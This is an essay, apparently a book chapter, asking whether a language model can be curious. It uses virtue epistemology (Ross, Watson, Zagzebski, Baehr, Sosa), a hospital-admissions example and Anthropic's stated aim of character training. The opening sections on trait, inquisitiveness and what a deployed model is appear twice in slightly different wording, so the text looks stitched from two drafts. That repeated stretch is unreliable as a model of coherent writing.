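# Can a language model be curious, and what behaviour would show it?

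## Curiosity as a trait, and what a deployed language model is

Curiosity is the wish to know or understand something. People also use the word for a character trait that some have more of than others. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce a lot of text that would suggest curiosity if a person had written it. For example, suppose a hospital administrator gives a model a table of admissions and asks for monthly totals. The model returns the correct totals. Then, without being prompted, it points out that the table shows no admissions on any Tuesday in March and asks whether the ward was closed on those days or rows are missing.

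Curiosity is one possible explanation for the model's question about the Tuesdays, but there are others. Missing rows would make the March total wrong, so the model may have asked as part of doing the task carefully. The company that runs the product may have instructed it to flag anomalies. Training may have given it a habit of questioning something in any table. Or it may be imitating what human analysts tend to write under tables like this one. Each of these explanations fits the single question, and several could be true at once.

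The same difficulty arises with people. A student who asks one good question in a seminar may be curious, or may want the lecturer to notice her, and her teachers would watch her for a term before judging whether she was curious. Watching a model in the same way requires first deciding what "curious" means and what there is to watch in a language model.

### State, trait and virtue

In *The virtue of curiosity* (2020), the philosopher Lewis Ross distinguishes the state of curiosity, which is feeling curious about something now, from the trait, which is a lasting tendency to feel that way. One of his examples, a student of twentieth-century European history, can illustrate the difference. She reads about hyperinflation in the Weimar Republic, the German state after the First World War, and wonders why it happened. Her wondering is the state of curiosity, which may soon pass and which even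 quite incurious people have from time to time. She has the trait if she often reacts this way, for example to an odd clause in a contract or a bird she cannot identify, even when she has no exam to prepare for.

Having the trait is still some way from having a virtue. Ross considers the simple proposal that the virtue of curiosity is a disposition to be curious often and to try to satisfy the curiosity, and he rejects it, because a person can be curious often and badly. He asks that the disposition be discerning, exacting and timely. A discerning student wants to know the causes of the hyperinflation as well as its dates. If she is exacting, she will not settle for the answer that the Republic adopted imprudent economic policies, which is true and gives her almost no insight; nor will she spend months on links in the causal story too small to explain anything. And if her curiosity is timely,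 Weimar does not keep breaking in while she is trying to work out something else. (Virtue theorists disagree about what more the virtue needs, above all about motive.)

A model could have the trait of curiosity without that trait being a virtue in it, so an argument against the virtue is often no argument against the trait. For example, a model that asked about every irregular cell in every table, however trivial, might count as curious, but its curiosity would not be a virtue.

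Whether a model can be curious also depends on how the trait is defined. Ross defines it as a disposition to *experience* curiosity. Taken strictly, this excludes any system without feelings, however it behaves. On a more neutral definition, a trait is a standing disposition to act, attend or feel in a certain way across many situations. Such a disposition might involve feeling but need not, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether a model can be curious.

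Psychologists have mostly studied curiosity as a state. In the influential information-gap theory, set out in *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994), curiosity is a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Their attention settles on the gap, which produces an unpleasant sense of lacking something, and they seek the missing information to relieve that feeling. The theory is meant to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint once satisfied. A later paper that builds on the theory, *The demand for and avoidance of information*, describes the gaps as specific unanswered questions that capture attention, and points out that people make real sacrifices to get answers for which they have no practical use. The theory therefore involves both noticing a gap and feeling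 deprived by it. In the hospital table example, a model might well register internally that expected rows are absent, but it is much harder to say whether anything in it corresponds to the deprivation, and its question about Tuesdays does not settle that.

### Curiosity and inquisitiveness

The administrator saw a question, which is a mark of inquisitiveness, a narrower trait than curiosity. Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, describes the virtuously curious person as characteristically motivated to acquire worthwhile epistemic goods, such as knowledge and understanding, that she lacks or believes she lacks. The virtuously inquisitive person is characteristically motivated and able to engage sincerely in good questioning. Inquisitiveness is therefore the form of curiosity expressed by asking questions. A history student who spends a week silently studying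 the Weimar budget figures in the library may be as curious as anyone in her year, but if she never asks anything, she is not inquisitive.

Watson treats good questioning as a skill that takes judgement about what to ask, when and where to ask it, whom to ask, and how to put it. A perfectly phrased question can still miss the information that matters, and the right question can go to someone who doesn't know the answer. The model's question is tolerably good by this standard. It concerns something that affects the total, and the model asks it of a person who plausibly knows the answer, while she can still correct the table. A closing line such as "Would you like a chart of these figures?" is also a question, but its purpose is to move the job along, not to learn anything about the admissions.

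This distinction matters when looking for evidence of curiosity. Most people use a language model through a chat window, where its questions are the easiest thing to count, so studies of model curiosity can easily become studies of inquisitiveness. A model with access to the hospital's calendar might look up the Tuesdays without asking anybody. That could also be a sign of curiosity, but a count of the model's questions would not include it.

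### What a deployed language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of how such a network comes to hold a conversation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in its first stage of training, pretraining, it learns to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

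$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. When the network's estimate is poor, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly, and it repeats this over text and code that often totals trillions of words. To write, the network selects a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

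Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use as an assistant. Given the administrator's request, it might well continue with three more requests of the same kind, because its training text contains lists of requests. In post-training, developers train the model to answer, first on curated examples of prompts and good responses, then on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Any regular tendency to ask about odd data comes from pretraining, post-training or the text the model receives while in use.

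A deployed model is a trained model in use. Its weights normally stay fixed, so the administrator's conversation does not change them, but the text the model receives varies from one use to the next. That text usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that offers the product. The conversation follows and grows with each turn. If the model has tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, their results are added to the text. Some products also have a memory, typically notes from earlier sessions that the software inserts into later ones. Without a memory, the model starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Many copies of the same weights can run at once, each on different text.

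A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, because it would break if someone did. A model with fixed weights has dispositions in much the same sense. Their form is rather exact, because the weights determine how probable each continuation of any given text is. A disposition towards curiosity would then be, at the least, a tendency to produce continuations that pursue an explanation, across a wide range of texts that contain something unexplained, and to do so more often than when there is nothing to explain.

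The last condition matters most for the Tuesday question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model queries a cell in nine tables out of ten, whether or not anything is wrong with them. A second model queries nine in ten tables that contain an oddity, but only one in twenty that don't. With only one odd table, the administrator can't tell these models apart, because both would very probably have asked a question. A hundred clean tables would separate them easily, since the first model would query about ninety and the second about five. Only the second model shows anything that looks like curiosity, and even its figures could be the result of good error-checking habits.

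A model's silence is just as hard to interpret. A system prompt that forbids follow-up questions would have suppressed the remark about Tuesdays without changing the weights. Millière and Buckner make the general point using cognitive science's distinction between performance, what a system does on an occasion, and competence, what it is capable of. Success on a task is at best evidence of competence that other evidence could overturn, and a failure may have a cause unrelated to the capacity under study.

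The system prompt also makes it unclear whether the model or the product has the disposition. If the hospital's software supplier wrote "ask about anything unusual" into the prompt, the product tends to ask because it was instructed to, and the weights alone may lack that tendency. A trait of the model itself should persist across a reasonable range of prompts. Memory matters too. The history student's question about Weimar can grow over years into a dissertation. If the administrator replies that the ward closes on Tuesdays in March, a model without memory between conversations can use that answer only until the conversation ends. It would still be disposed to ask questions, but it couldn't build on the answers in later conversations.

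Some readers will think a language model cannot be curious because it only predicts tokens, a form of inference that Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference leaves out the later training that optimises the network for other things, and it equates the objective that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. I agree with their diagnosis, but I would be cautious about how far it reaches.

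## Curiosity as a trait, and what a deployed language model is

Curiosity is the wish to know or understand something. The word also describes a character trait, which some people have more of than others. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now often produce text that would seem to show curiosity if a person had written it. For example, a hospital administrator might give a model a table of admissions and ask for monthly totals. The model returns the correct totals, then points out, unprompted, that the table shows no admissions on any Tuesday in March and asks whether the ward was closed on those days or rows are missing.

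The model may have asked about the Tuesdays for reasons other than curiosity. Missing rows would make the March total wrong, so the question may have been part of doing the task carefully. The company that runs the product may have instructed the model to flag anomalies. Training may have left it with a habit of finding something to question in any table. Or the text may follow what human analysts tend to write under tables like this one. Each of these explanations fits the single question, and several could be true at once.

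The same difficulty arises with people. A student who asks one good question in a seminar may be curious or may want the lecturer to notice her, and her teachers would watch her for a term before deciding which. Watching a model in the same way requires first deciding what "curious" means and what there is in a language model to watch.

### State, trait and virtue

In *The virtue of curiosity* (2020), the philosopher Lewis Ross separates the state of curiosity, a felt episode of being curious about something, from the trait, a lasting tendency to have such episodes. One of his examples, a student of twentieth-century European history, illustrates the difference. If she reads about hyperinflation in Weimar Germany and wonders why it happened, she is in the state of curiosity, which may be brief and which even incurious people sometimes experience. She has the trait if she is generally like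 this, so that an odd clause in a contract or a bird she can't identify also makes her wonder, even when she has no exam to prepare for.

Having the trait is still some way from having a virtue. Ross considers the simple proposal that the virtue of curiosity is a disposition to be curious often and to try to satisfy the curiosity, and he rejects it, because a person can be curious often and badly. He asks that the disposition be discerning, exacting and timely. A discerning student wants to know the causes of the hyperinflation as well as its dates. If she is exacting, she will not settle for the answer that the Republic adopted imprudent economic policies, which is true and gives her almost no insight; nor will she spend months on links in the causal story too small to explain anything. And if her curiosity is timely, Weimar does not keep breaking in while she is trying to work out something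 else. (Virtue theorists disagree about what more the virtue needs, above all about motive.)

A model could be curious without its curiosity being a virtue, so an argument that the curiosity isn't a virtue often doesn't show that the model lacks it. For example, a model that queried every irregular cell in every table, however trivial, might fairly be called curious, but its curiosity would not be a virtue.

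Ross defines the trait of curiosity as a disposition to *experience* the feeling of curiosity. Taken strictly, this excludes any system without feelings, whatever it does. A more neutral definition treats a trait as a standing disposition to act, attend or feel in a certain way across many situations. Under this definition, a trait may involve feeling but doesn't have to, so the definition alone doesn't settle whether a model can be curious.

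The information-gap theory is an influential psychological account of curiosity as a state. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, interprets curiosity as a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in their knowledge or understanding. Their attention settles on the gap, they feel they lack something, and they seek the missing information to get rid of that feeling. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint once satisfied, which earlier theories had not done. A later paper that builds on the theory, *The demand for and avoidance of information*, describes the gaps as specific unanswered questions that capture attention, and points out that people make real sacrifices to get answers they have no practical use for. In the hospital table example, a model might well register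 internally that expected rows are absent. It is much harder to say whether anything in the model corresponds to the deprivation, and the model's asking about Tuesdays does not settle that.

### Curiosity and inquisitiveness

The administrator saw a question, which is a sign of a narrower trait, inquisitiveness. Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, describes the virtuously curious person as characteristically motivated to acquire worthwhile epistemic goods, such as knowledge and understanding, that she lacks or believes she lacks. The virtuously inquisitive person is characteristically motivated and able to engage sincerely in good questioning. Inquisitiveness is therefore a restricted form of curiosity, expressed by asking questions. A history student who spends a week silently studying the Weimar budget figures in the library may be as curious as anyone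 in her year, but if she never asks anything, she is not inquisitive.

Watson treats good questioning as a skill that takes judgement about what to ask, when and where to ask it, whom to ask, and how to phrase it. Someone can phrase a question perfectly and still miss the information that matters, or ask the right question of a person who doesn't know the answer. The model's question does fairly well by these criteria. It is about something that affects the total, and it is put to a person who plausibly knows the answer while she can still correct the table. A closing line such as "Would you like a chart of these figures?" is also a question, but it serves to move the job along and not to learn anything about the admissions.

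Most people meet a language model through a chat window, where its questions are the easiest thing to count, so a study of model curiosity can easily end up measuring inquisitiveness instead. A model with access to the hospital's calendar might look up the Tuesdays without asking anybody, and a count of its questions would miss this candidate sign of curiosity.

### What a deployed language model is

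A language model is an artificial neural network, a large arrangement of simple computing units whose connections each carry a number called a weight. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a plain account of how such a network comes to hold a conversation. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in its first stage of training, pretraining, it learns to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

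$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. Training adjusts the weights little by little to improve these estimates, on text and code that often total trillions of words. To write, the network produces a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not much use as an assistant. Given the administrator's request, it might write three more requests of the same kind. In post-training, developers teach the model to answer by training it on curated examples of prompts and responses, and then use human rankings of responses to favour helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Any regular tendency to ask about odd data comes from these two stages or from the text the model receives while in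 use.

A deployed model is a trained model in use. Its weights normally stay fixed, so the administrator's conversation does not change them. The text given to the network varies from one use to the next. It usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that offers the product. The conversation follows and grows with each turn. If the model has tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, their results also enter the text. Some products add a memory, typically notes from earlier sessions that the software inserts into later ones. Without a memory, the model starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones. Many copies of the same weights can run at once, each on different text.

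A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, because it would break if someone did. A model with fixed weights has dispositions in much the same sense, and they can be defined fairly precisely, because the weights determine how probable each continuation of any given text is. A disposition towards curiosity would then be, at the least, a tendency to pursue unexplained things across a wide range of texts that contain them, and to inquire more often in those texts than in texts with nothing to explain.

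The Tuesday question lacks that comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model queries a cell in nine tables out of ten, whether or not anything is wrong with them. A second model queries nine in ten of the tables that contain an oddity, but only one in twenty of those that don't. Both would very probably have asked about the administrator's single odd table, so that case can't distinguish them. But given a hundred clean tables, the first model would query about ninety and the second about five. Only the second model's behaviour looks like curiosity, because it responds to the oddity, and even then good error-checking habits could produce the same figures.

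The absence of curious behaviour is just as hard to interpret. A system prompt that forbids follow-up questions would have suppressed the remark about Tuesdays without changing the model's weights. Millière and Buckner make the general point using a distinction from cognitive science between performance (what a system does on a task) and competence (the underlying ability). Success is at best defeasible evidence of competence, and failure may have a cause unrelated to the ability being studied.

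The system prompt also makes it unclear what has the disposition. If the hospital's software supplier wrote "ask about anything unusual" into the prompt, the product has a tendency that the weights alone may lack. A trait of the model itself should persist across at least a reasonable range of prompts. Without memory, the model would keep its disposition to ask questions but could not build on the answers in later conversations. The history student's question about Weimar can grow over years into a dissertation, whereas if the administrator replies that the ward closes on Tuesdays in March, the model can use that answer only until the conversation ends.

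The fact that a language model predicts tokens does not show that it cannot be curious. Millière and Buckner call this form of inference the redescription fallacy. It ignores the later training that optimises the network for other things, and it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that any model is curious.

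### What one developer says it wants

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it wants them to have such traits. In 2024 it reported that Claude 3 was its first model to receive "character training", a part of post-training meant to instil richer traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Anthropic now states this aim in *Claude's Constitution*, a description of the values and behaviour it intends for Claude, which it also uses in training. It hopes that Claude has a genuine character across its interactions, and the first trait it lists is "an intellectual curiosity that delights in learning and discussing ideas across every domain", followed by warmth, playful wit, directness and a commitment to honesty and ethics.

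The word "delights" describes a motive or a feeling as well as a behaviour, so Anthropic's aim is fairly close to the virtue theorists' standard. A model could ask good questions at the right moments, which would satisfy most users, without delighting in anything.

In the preface, Anthropic gives two reasons for applying terms like "virtue" and "wisdom" to an AI. It expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because human text played such a large role in Claude's training, and it thinks that encouraging certain human-like qualities may be actively desirable. Both reasons concern how the vocabulary affects Claude, not whether the words are true of Claude in the way they are true of a person. When discussing emotions, Anthropic expressly declines to say whether Claude's are "real". The Decoder's news report *Anthropic rewrites Claude's rulebook to explain why values matter* (2026)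 warned that such humanising language could be a problem, since users already experience psychological effects when they perceive chatbots as conscious.

The document is weak evidence about the models themselves. It shows what the training aims at, and Anthropic grants in its announcement, *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it. Anthropic also acknowledges a commercial incentive that might affect which traits it elicits. An assistant that seems interested is pleasant to talk to, which gives the company a reason to want the appearance of curiosity whether or not the model is curious.

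Finding out what the training achieved means looking at many conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and placed the values Claude expressed along four axes, one of which might run from emotional warmth to rigour. Its subject was values in general, but a disposition to curiosity would also have to show up as a pattern across many conversations. The study compared several models, each with slightly different character training, so the answer to "Is Claude curious?" may differ from one Claude model to another.

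Some people hold that a language model cannot be curious because it has no desire to know anything. Others define a trait as a pattern of behaviour together with its causes, and accept that a model can have one if both are present. A third group attributes the trait to the character the model plays. The three groups disagree about motive, the quality of the model's questions, and whether the disposition is stable.

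## What virtue accounts require of an inquisitive person

Virtue epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies excellences in seeking and handling knowledge. Many virtue epistemologists, called responsibilists, treat these excellences as character traits and model them on moral virtues such as courage. Typical examples are open-mindedness, intellectual humility and inquisitiveness. Responsibilists set a harder standard for an inquisitive person than most of us would, because they care why she asks questions as well as how well she asks them. They disagree about parts of that standard, so a language model might meet one philosopher's version and fail another's.

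### Zagzebski's definition of a virtue

Much of the later work builds on or argues with Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996). She defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person". It involves a "characteristic motivation to produce a certain desired end" and "reliable success in bringing about ...". In the intellectual virtues, the underlying motivation is for knowledge, in a broad sense that includes understanding and other epistemic goods.

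By this definition a virtue must be "enduring", so the one good question that the hospital administrator's model produced about the missing Tuesdays could be a sign of a virtue but not the virtue itself.

Virtues are acquired, which separates them from natural gifts. Someone may be born with good eyesight, but King (2014) points out in *What Are Intellectual Virtues?* that nobody is born with open-mindedness or intellectual courage. People get these through instruction and practice. Ross describes the orthodox view slightly more strongly, saying that having a virtue depends, loosely, on a person's own effort and choices over a lifetime. The difference hardly matters for people, who usually help form their own characters, but it could matter for a language model, which acquires its habits through training that people choose for it.

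A virtue, unlike a skill, has to show itself when the occasion arises and has to come from the right motive. Watson (2018), in *Educating for Good Questioning*, explains the difference with a pianist and an honest man. The pianist can give up playing and keep her skill, and she is still skilled if she plays only for money. A man who stops telling the truth when he ought to tell it is no longer honest, and we wouldn't normally call him virtuously honest if he told it only for money. A model that could produce excellent questions on request, but never asked any otherwise, would have a skill, like the pianist, but not the virtue of inquisitiveness.

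Zagzebski understands a motivation as a persistent tendency to be moved by a certain kind of motive, which she identifies by the end it aims at and the emotion underlying it. On her account, then, wanting knowledge has an emotional side. She also holds that a person who wants the right end but does not reliably bring it about does not have the virtue.

### Watson on sincere and good questioning

Lani Watson applies this scheme to inquisitiveness. Her doctoral thesis, *Why Ask* (Watson 2015), defines the inquisitive person as someone who "is characteristically motivated to engage sincerely in good questioning." Her later wording, "motivated and able", makes explicit an ability that the thesis already requires.

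The word "sincerely" excludes cases like that of a pupil who reliably asks relevant questions in science class because some lazy classmates are paying him a pound for each one. He has no interest in the answers. To his teacher, who doesn't know about the payments, he looks exactly like an inquisitive pupil. Watson says he isn't one, because a sincere questioner genuinely wants to improve their epistemic standing on the subject (their stock of knowledge, understanding and the like), which Watson also describes as wanting to know or understand the answer.

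Those two glosses on sincerity differ in one common case. A good teacher often asks a question she can already answer, because working it out will help the class. She wants to improve her pupils' epistemic standing but has no wish to learn the answer herself. Watson expressly allows the improvement to be in someone else's standing, so we should probably keep the broader gloss. Under that gloss, a model that asked a student a leading question in a geometry lesson would not be insincere merely because it could already produce the proof. It would still have to ask because it wanted the student to understand.

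"Good questioning" is a skill, which Watson defines as acting competently in order to elicit worthwhile information. It has several parts.

To decide what to ask, the questioner has to work out what information she already has, what she is missing, and whether the missing information is worth getting. Asking a detective at a crime scene what she had for lunch is a poor choice of question if her lunch has nothing to do with the case.

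An inquisitive person's question should be accurate, efficient and in a suitable medium. Watson gives an example of someone who wants to know the time and asks a friend by letter, which is a poor choice of medium.

An inquisitive person needs to judge whom to ask, and when and where to ask them. Someone who needs to know which platform her train leaves from does better to ask a guard than a passenger hunting for his tickets, and asking a colleague about her lunch plans is no use at five in the afternoon.

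Watson tested some of this on schoolchildren with a game of finding coins hidden on a picture map. For each coin, a pupil heard a clue and could ask up to three yes-or-no questions before opening one of the doors. When the clue was that the coin was surrounded by petals, a girl Watson calls Hazel asked whether the flower was red, learned that it was, and used her other two questions to eliminate two of the three red flowers. When Harpreet heard that a coin was in the sea, he said "Ship", learned that this was right, and opened a door without asking which ship. He used the same approach for four clues in a row and found one coin. Watson attributes that coin to luck because two possible places were still left when he chose. Hazel found her coins through her questions. We can't learn much from the game about whom or when to ask, since the rules fixed both, but we can use it to separate skill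 from luck.

A good questioner need not be nice. Watson accepts that a hurtful or embarrassing question can be skilful if it gets the information. The skill also comes in degrees, and its parts depend on one another. For example, if the detective's three-year-old is the only person at the scene, it makes sense to change the question.

Cabral (2024), in *Social Inquisitiveness*, rewrites Watson's account as four norms: sincerity, a clear and worthwhile target, a suitable context, and clarity. An inquisitive person meets them consistently and habitually. He also offers a useful test for skill: a skilled questioner will get the right answer if the person asked is well placed to give it. Skill then depends on the question rather than on the luck of who happens to be listening.

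Watson's account is less clear about people who ask plenty of sincere questions on poor subjects. She describes one pupil who wants to know the colour of her teacher's kitchen walls, another who only wants to know what will be in Friday's test, and a third who spends a year on the number of rocks on the moon. In her thesis, she says that all three want to ask good questions but lack the virtue, which is hard to reconcile with her own definition. In her later paper, she explains such cases more neatly by saying that these questions aren't good questioning, because the information isn't worthwhile. In everyday speech, we could still call all three pupils inquisitive.

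### Ross on where curiosity comes from

Ross writes about curiosity, a broader trait than inquisitiveness. He says it should be discerning, exacting and timely, because it can go wrong through excess as well as deficiency. Someone obsessed with football transfers lacks discernment, and so does someone with no curiosity about nature, history or the arts, though Ross admits to a mild elitism here. Someone can fail to be exacting by giving up at the first setback, or by spending years on a perpetual motion machine despite overwhelming evidence that it can't work. An academic whose curiosity about new ideas keeps her from finishing any project fails on timeliness, even if the ideas are good.

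Ross thinks these faults have one explanation. The function of curiosity is to motivate inquiry, and we learn far more from some inquiries than from others. Since we have limited energy and ability, a virtuous person's curiosity tends to move her towards the more fertile ones.

He next considers motive, using the case of Clement, a scientist who reliably becomes curious about the latest controversies and looks into them to gain knowledge. Clement has cultivated this habit because it wins him recognition, lets him outdo his rivals and increases his influence. When a rival explains a puzzling phenomenon first, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in having his curiosity satisfied.

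Clement may be fully discerning, exacting and timely, but Ross denies that he has the virtue, because his wish for knowledge depends on his wish for acclaim. He seeks epistemic goods but does not appreciate them. Ross compares him to a man who gives money to anti-smoking causes only because cigar smoke reminds him of a relative he dislikes. The money does some good, but the man isn't responding to anything wrong with the tobacco industry.

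Zagzebski disagrees, by Ross's account of her. Hobbes thought that the desire for knowledge was at bottom a desire for power, and she holds that even if he were right it would make no difference to who has intellectual virtue. On that view Clement could pass. Ross seems closer to how most people would judge Clement, but his objection is narrower than it may look. What counts against Clement is that his interest would go if the acclaim went. A child who takes up chemistry to please her father, and then comes to love it, has a similar history without the same dependence. (A trained model's habits always have a history of this general sort, so it makes a difference whether one asks about their origin or about what sustains them now.)

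Ross thinks Clement was really curious, not merely ambitious. A Bond villain consumed by the question of whether 007 has fallen into his trap is curious, though he wants to know for the sake of world domination. A football supporter who wonders about the score is curious because he wants his team to win. Scientists and philosophers generally agree that simple animals can be curious too, and nobody supposes that a fieldmouse appreciates intellectual goods. So an agent can be curious without the right kind of motive, though the virtue of curiosity requires one.

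Curiosity differs from merely wanting an answer. If your boss asks you to find out how many reams of paper are in the cupboard, you will want to know and will go and count, but you needn't be curious about it. Ross says that curiosity typically arises from within, whereas a desire for an answer can come directly from outside. In a similar example from Watson, a pupil has to write a paper on a scientific question but can't think of one. His teacher suggests asking why the planets' orbits are elliptical, and the pupil writes an accurate and rigorous paper. Watson doesn't call him inquisitive, even though he inquired very well, because the question came from his teacher.

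Most of a deployed model's work is like counting the paper in the cupboard, since somebody asks for something and the model finds it. The administrator's monthly totals were work of this kind, but her model's question about the Tuesdays was not, unless the software supplier had told it in the system prompt to flag anomalies. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp even for people. Someone sent to count the paper might find four hundred reams and start to wonder who ordered them. She would then be curious, even though her boss had sent her to the cupboard.

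For Ross, the right motive is a "non-instrumental appreciation of epistemic goods". His example of a hiker is meant to show that a curious person can have this motive without thinking about the value of knowledge. Hamish, on a walking holiday, starts to wonder what causes earthquakes and whether Ben Nevis is growing or shrinking. If you asked him why he cared, he might say that he likes to learn about nature, or that it's fun to find out how geologists think. Ross takes these ordinary answers as good evidence of a virtuous motive. They show that Hamish is sensitive to what makes geology worth looking into, such as its explanations of how the landscape formed, even though he never thinks of the words "knowledge" and "understanding".

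Ross borrows the idea from moral philosophy, where some people hold that the best motive for helping a person in pain is her pain, and that the thought "this is the right thing to do" is irrelevant or even slightly off-putting. For inquiry, he allows both kinds of motive. Miles, another of his characters, isn't naturally good at logic and finds the exercises frustrating, but he does many of them because he sees that they will be good for his mind. Ross admires Miles, who has an intellectually good motive for inquiry, but says that he isn't curious. Clement is curious but lacks a good motive.

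Ross defines the virtue of curiosity as a disposition to experience curiosity that is suitably discerning, exacting and timely, and that rests on appreciating epistemic goods for their own sake. He allows for mixed motives, which nearly everyone has, and says that a person's curiosity is virtuous to the extent that she has this appreciation. He declines to set a threshold. He also offers no single test for the motive, and relies instead on the ordinary evidence we use to judge what people value.

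Ross and Watson would both fault the pupil who asks only about Friday's test, but for different reasons. He sincerely wants the answer, so Watson has to say that the information isn't worth much. Ross can say more simply that the boy wants it for his marks. In her later essay on collaboration, Watson comes closer to Ross and describes curiosity as an intrinsic motivation to get epistemic goods. She adds that the difference between intrinsic and external motivation matters in practice, because a research team working only for money or promotion may lose interest once the pay rise comes through. She cites studies in which an external reward seemed to weaken people's existing interest in a task, although she grants that the effects of rewards are complicated and sometimes positive. If she is right, curiosity that depends on a reward is likely to last only as long as the reward does.

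Jason Baehr, another responsibilist, adds a requirement about feeling. Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies (2023), in *Why We Should Be Curious about Each Other*, report that he sees intellectual virtues as strengths of character that aim at something like truth, knowledge, understanding or wisdom and contribute to a person's worth. Each has four dimensions: competence, motivation, judgement and affect. A virtuously curious person can therefore ask the right questions, asks them out of love of knowledge, judges well what to pursue and how far, and enjoys both the pursuit and what she finds. Clement would fail on pleasure as well as on motive. Someone who meets the other three requirements but feels no pleasure also lacks the virtue, though Bortolotti and Murphy-Hollies stress that this doesn't mean she has a vice.

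### Does the virtue require success?

Zagzebski holds that an intellectual virtue must be reliable. Ross lists Julia Driver as agreeing with her, and James Montmarquet and Baehr as disagreeing. The argument for requiring reliability is that we value intellectual virtues because they help us to get knowledge and true beliefs, so a trait that regularly failed to do this would hardly count as one.

Ross has three arguments against extending the reliability requirement to curiosity. The first is that we judge people's curiosity before they have looked into anything. We can admire a girl's curiosity about the stars, and think less of her brother's curiosity about transfer fees, without waiting to see what either finds out. This is the weakest of the three arguments, because a defender of the requirement can reply that we are estimating how the girl's inquiries would tend to go, just as we call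 a driver reliable before she sets off.

His second argument is better. Curiosity gets inquiry started, and other virtues, such as conscientiousness, impartiality and tenacity, determine whether it goes well. If an appropriately curious person inquires in a haphazard way and learns nothing, the fault lies in those other traits, and it would be odd to conclude that she wasn't virtuously curious.

The third is that admirable curiosity can make a person less reliable. People drawn to the hardest questions at the edge of a science will usually fail to answer them. Ptolemy's curiosity about the cosmos deserves praise even though his conclusions were wrong. Ross doesn't think any of this is decisive, and he concedes that a hopeless inquirer isn't intellectually virtuous overall. He claims only that such a person can still have the virtue of curiosity.

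Watson keeps a success condition but applies it to questioning rather than learning. She describes two pupils who both learn nothing. The first asks sincere, sensible questions of a teacher who has resolved to lie in every answer. The second is fascinated by the refraction of light, but his questions are confused and irrelevant. Watson thinks the first may well be inquisitive and the second is not, because only the second pupil's failure is due to him. On her account, all intellectual virtues share the goal of improving epistemic standing, and each also has its own goal, which for inquisitiveness is good questioning. An inquisitive person must succeed at good questioning and aim at improving epistemic standing, but she doesn't have to achieve that improvement.

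This moves Watson away from Zagzebski, but perhaps not very far. Zagzebski could say that a virtue need only be reliable in ordinary surroundings, just as a person can have good eyesight without seeing in the dark. A lying teacher would then not count against the first boy's virtue. They would still disagree about Ptolemy, who went wrong because his questions were difficult.

Watson doesn't really contradict Ross about the boy with the confused questions. He could be virtuously curious about light but not virtuously inquisitive, because he can't ask about it properly. A language model could in principle be the opposite, asking skilful questions without being curious. The choice between Zagzebski's and Watson's versions of success also affects what one would have to observe. The model's question is no worse if the administrator never replies, or wrongly says that the ward closes on Tuesdays.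 Zagzebski's version would require following up what the model's questions led to, whereas Watson's could be applied to the questions themselves and the circumstances in which the model asked them.

### Competence without a special motive

The other main school, virtue reliabilism, does not require a motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Ernest Sosa considers an intellectual virtue to be an innate ability or acquired habit that lets someone reliably achieve an intellectual good such as truth. Good memory and good eyesight count as virtues on this view, although King and Zagzebski exclude them.

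On this definition, the boy who earns a pound a question could have a virtue, provided his questions reliably drew out true answers, and so could Clement. Watson grants that good questioning, as a skill, might plausibly count as a virtue in this sense, although she prefers to keep the word for traits of character. The two schools may not really conflict. As Ross describes them, reliabilists mainly want to explain what makes a belief knowledge, while responsibilists want to evaluate the person. A reliabilist could call the paid boy's questioning competent and still agree that he doesn't care about science.

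The table lists the conditions and what each would require of a language model. The condition about feeling is easy to overlook because Ross includes it within his definition ("to experience") and Zagzebski within her notion of a motive.

| Condition | Who asks for it | What it would mean for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring | All of them; Sosa speaks of a stable disposition | The model tends to inquire across many conversations and a reasonable range of system prompts |
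| Cultivated | Zagzebski and King (acquired); Ross describes the orthodox view as requiring effort and choice; Sosa also accepts innate abilities | Training produced the tendency; on the stricter reading, the model's own efforts or choices also helped to form it |
| Arising from within | Ross, as typical of curiosity; Watson, in the case of the pupil who needed a topic | The model raises the question without an instruction from the user or the system prompt to do so |
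| Rightly motivated | Zagzebski, Watson and Baehr; Ross adds that the motive must be non-instrumental; Sosa does not ask for it | The model wants someone to know or understand the answer; for Ross, this must not depend on a further aim such as approval |
| Felt | Ross (an experience of curiosity), Zagzebski (an emotion beneath the motive), Baehr (pleasure) | The model has feelings of interest or satisfaction |
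| Skilled | Watson (what, how, whom, when and where to ask); Baehr (competence and judgement); Ross only for what to be curious about, how far and when; Sosa (competence in general) | The model picks worthwhile gaps, words its questions clearly, and puts them to a suitable person or tool at a suitable time |
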